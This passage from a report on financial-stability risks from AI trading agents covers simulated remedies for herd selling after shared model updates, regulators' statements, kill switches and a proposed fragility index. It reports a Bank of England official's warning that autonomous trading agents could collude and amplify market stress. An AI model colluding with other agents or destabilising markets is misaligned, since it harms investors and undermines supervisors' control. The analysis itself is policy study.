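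| Combination plus ten providers and 60% personal forecasts | −62 ± 8 | +49 ± 111 |
| Strong forecasts: ten equal providers | +10 ± 10 | +44 ± 53 |
| Strong forecasts: personal forecasts, 80% | +17 ± 7 | +145 ± 26 |
| Strong forecasts: combination | −61 ± 12 | +117 ± 167 |

The margins are 95 percent intervals. In the last three rows, agents act more strongly on their forecasts, and Kohli compares these rows with a market where agents also act more strongly but no remedy is applied.

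Varied risk rules account for most of the combination's effect. Alone, they cut tail liquidation by 52 percent, and the other two measures reduce what is left by roughly a quarter. Varied rules help by spreading out the selling. If every agent sells when volatility passes 20 percent, they all sell on the same day. With volatility targets ranging from 15 to 25 percent, the selling starts earlier and happens in stages, while each client still has a risk limit.

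Adding random noise to each agent doesn't stop them from selling together, because the independent errors cancel out across thousands of agents. Each agent still trades on its own random error, though, and clients pay for those trades. With the strongest noise, portfolios turned over more than 11 times a year instead of about once.

The best remedy also depends on the rule that causes the selling. When Kohli gave every agent a volatility target, varying the rules cut tail liquidation by 65 percent and five-day trading cut it by 19 percent. When every agent instead cut its holdings after a large loss, five-day trading reduced tail liquidation by 34 percent and varying the rules reduced it by only 8 percent, which could be chance. Varying the rules did less in the second case because clients with different portfolios already reached their loss limits at different times. Slower selling reduced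 the further losses that pushed other clients over their limits.

Part of the benefit of ten-day trading may come from the way Kohli measures a fall. Under the simulation's price rule, selling in equal amounts over ten days makes the total fall only about 10 percent smaller than selling everything in one day, but it makes the worst five-day fall 33 percent smaller because half of the selling happens outside those five days. This problem does not affect five-day trading or Kohli's replays of seven historical crises, which measure the largest fall over the whole episode. In those replays, agents managed 10 percent of the market, and the combination reduced the largest fall they caused by 62 percent on average. In the 2020 crash, it cut the extra decline due to agents from 8.6 to 2.5 percentage points, though with a margin of 2.6 points.

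The combination also lowered tail liquidation by 59 to 70 percent under 14 other sets of assumptions. Its effect on clients was less consistent, so it is fairer to say that it had no measurable cost for them than that they gained. These results all come from one simulation, which left out other investors who might trade ahead of the agents and modeled selling while every model stays the same.

### Why several providers can still help

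A shared update is more like Kohli's error at a single provider than like ordinary selling. Provider diversification limits the damage from such an error because fewer agents receive it. The 0.2 percent in the table describes ordinary selling, which comes from risk checks that are the same on every model, so it doesn't show that diversification is useless against a shared update.

The combination of trading measures helps when an error reaches every provider's agents, a case where diversification cannot help. It cut the resulting fall from 1.22 to 0.64 percent.

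Varied risk rules protect against an update only if they are kept outside the base model, in ordinary program code that the update cannot change. This is an inference from the simulation, where the rules never change. Keeping the rules in code also makes them easier to test.

Diversification has drawbacks that the simulation leaves out. A deployer that uses several models has to write and test prompts for each. Ten providers also release more updates than one, and each update that moves 10 percent of a market to another convention makes 18 percent of deals fail until the updated agents adapt.

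A firm does not diversify a market by using several models itself. If every firm uses the same model for bargaining, bargaining across the market still depends on one provider, even if each firm uses other models for writing software and customer service. No single firm has a reason to keep that provider's share low.

### Trading halts and kill switches

A halt gives people time to find out what has happened and gives buyers time to arrive. The five-second pause in the 2010 Flash Crash appears to have worked this way, but the halts of October 1987 are harder to judge. Kohli's participation limit is milder because it slows only the agents. Its strictest version cut tail liquidation by 59 percent but applied on 54 percent of days, so it was closer to a permanent restriction than an emergency measure. When combined with the other measures, the limit applied on only 0.7 percent of days because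 those measures had already spread out the selling.

An early halt could also help save a cooperative habit. Suppose an update makes 40 of the 100 agents in the forecast-sharing market play safe. If trading stops at once and the provider restores the old model, all 100 will still share when trading resumes. If the halt comes later, the rollback works only if no more than 24 of the other 60 agents have stopped sharing by then. Stock exchanges can stop trading, but in most packaging or freight markets nobody has that power.

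Stopping the agents instead of the market is riskier because, if the agents supply many of the offers to buy, switching them off removes those offers when sellers need them most. A kill switch that stopped only the agents on the faulty version would do less harm, but its operator would need to know which agents those were.

### What the authorities have said

Financial authorities have discussed shared models for several years, and the Bank of England has recently published the most on the subject. Its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that widespread use of a few common models or datasets could lead firms to take correlated positions and then sell together in a crisis. It also warned that a hidden flaw in a common model could make many banks misjudge the same risks.

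At that time, the committee found that fully autonomous trading did not yet appear to be widespread. In the Bank's 2024 survey, firms described only 2 percent of their AI uses as fully autonomous, and about half said they only partly understood the AI they used. The committee planned to watch the market shares of AI providers and said that greater reliance on common models might require different forms of oversight. In October 2025, committee member Jonathan Hall told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets for now, the journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

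Parliament's Treasury Committee called for faster action, including AI-specific stress tests. It also wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would bring them under the financial regulators' oversight. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter dated April 1, Breeden (2026) rejected the charge that the Bank of England was waiting to see what happened. The letter described work with foreign authorities to simulate when trading agents might herd, and confirmed that the government had not yet designated any company.

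In her June speech, Breeden said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but this could change quickly. She asked whether markets would need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. She also raised the idea of building public policy goals into agents' objectives. If a provider trained such a goal into its base model, that would also be a shared update. Even a sensible goal, such as not selling when prices fall rapidly, could change many agents' behavior on the same day.

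Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called for an AI kill switch at the end of September (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). In November, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

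The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee met a week after that report. Its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) notes that recent incidents had shown how hard agents are to control, individually or in groups, and that shared providers were tying firms more closely together. The committee treated this mainly as an operational risk, meaning the risk that systems fail or come under attack. It judged that the critical third parties regime would only partially address some of the risks from frontier AI. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the November assessment considered agents at different institutions responding to similar information.

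| Statement | On shared models or similar behavior | How updates come up |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England analysis, April 2025 | Correlated positions from a few common models or datasets | Models that keep learning from new data, and the CrowdStrike outage |
| Breeden's letter, April 2026 | Simulations of herding among trading agents | Not discussed |
| Breeden's speech, June 2026 | Agents that react alike to the same triggers | Software patches, and the CrowdStrike outage |
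| Policy committee's record, November 2026 | Dependence on common providers | Security patches |

The Bank came closest to discussing a shared update in 2025, when it remarked that advanced models can learn from new data, so their outputs change over time. Otherwise, it treats updates as something that can stop a system from working. Hedgeweek reports the same emphasis in the Bank's July 2026 assessment, which expected AI to require more frequent software upgrades and therefore more disruption while firms install them. Disruption in this sense would not include an update that leaves every agent running but makes them all more cautious.

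The Financial Stability Board's October 2025 monitoring report treated supplier dependence and correlated behavior separately, although a shared update combines the two. In June 2026, the board began consulting on sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI, as Breeden mentions. Practices for individual firms can improve testing and pinning, but a firm cannot learn from them alone how many of its rivals will change on the same day.

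### The central banks' simulation

The herding work that Breeden described is now called Project Logos. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, launched the simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on June 4, 2026. In the simulated market, language-model agents manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). Researchers will compare how the two groups interpret information and divide their money, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less correlated. The BIS also plans to study what happens under stress and which interventions change the agents' behavior.

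The planned output is a proof-of-concept report. The BIS lists the project as ongoing and has reported no results, so the project cannot yet support or contradict Kohli's findings.

The project's stated aims do not include studying model updates, but its design would suit that well. Researchers could move one agent or many to a new model version partway through a run, then repeat the run with a staged rollout, a trading halt and a rollback. This would test most of the remedies above under the same conditions, with real language models.

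### What supervisors could measure

A supervisor that wanted to act before a crash would need a warning sign, and Kohli proposes a fragility index. In its simplest form it is

*Y* × σ × √*q*,

where *Y* measures how strongly trades move prices, σ is the market's daily volatility and *q* is the typical size of the agents' combined net trade, as a share of a day's volume. With *Y* = 1, σ = 1.2 percent and *q* = 0.04, the index is 0.24 percent.

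Kohli calculated the index from the first half of each simulated economy and used it to forecast tail liquidation in the second half. In 80 economies set aside for the test, it explained 56 percent of the variation, while the concentration index *H* explained none. The supervisor needs only the agents' total trading, which platforms can add up without revealing any client's trades. With at least a million clients, the random noise added for privacy made almost no difference to a participation limit based on these totals.

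The index can show that a market has become fragile, but it may give no warning of the update that breaks it, because it assumes that agents will keep trading as they did before. If an update made their combined trades four times as large, the index would double only after the larger trades had reached the market.

To estimate the updated share *s*, supervisors would need to know which model version each large agent runs, whether its owner has pinned that version and when the provider will retire it. From March 18, 2027, British firms must follow new rules on reporting their important outside suppliers. The Bank of England expects these reports to reveal where many firms depend on the same company. Lists of suppliers would give a much better estimate of each model provider's share in finance than surveys of spending do. To calculate *s* from those shares, supervisors would also need reports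 of model versions and retirement dates, and would have to weight each agent by how much it trades.
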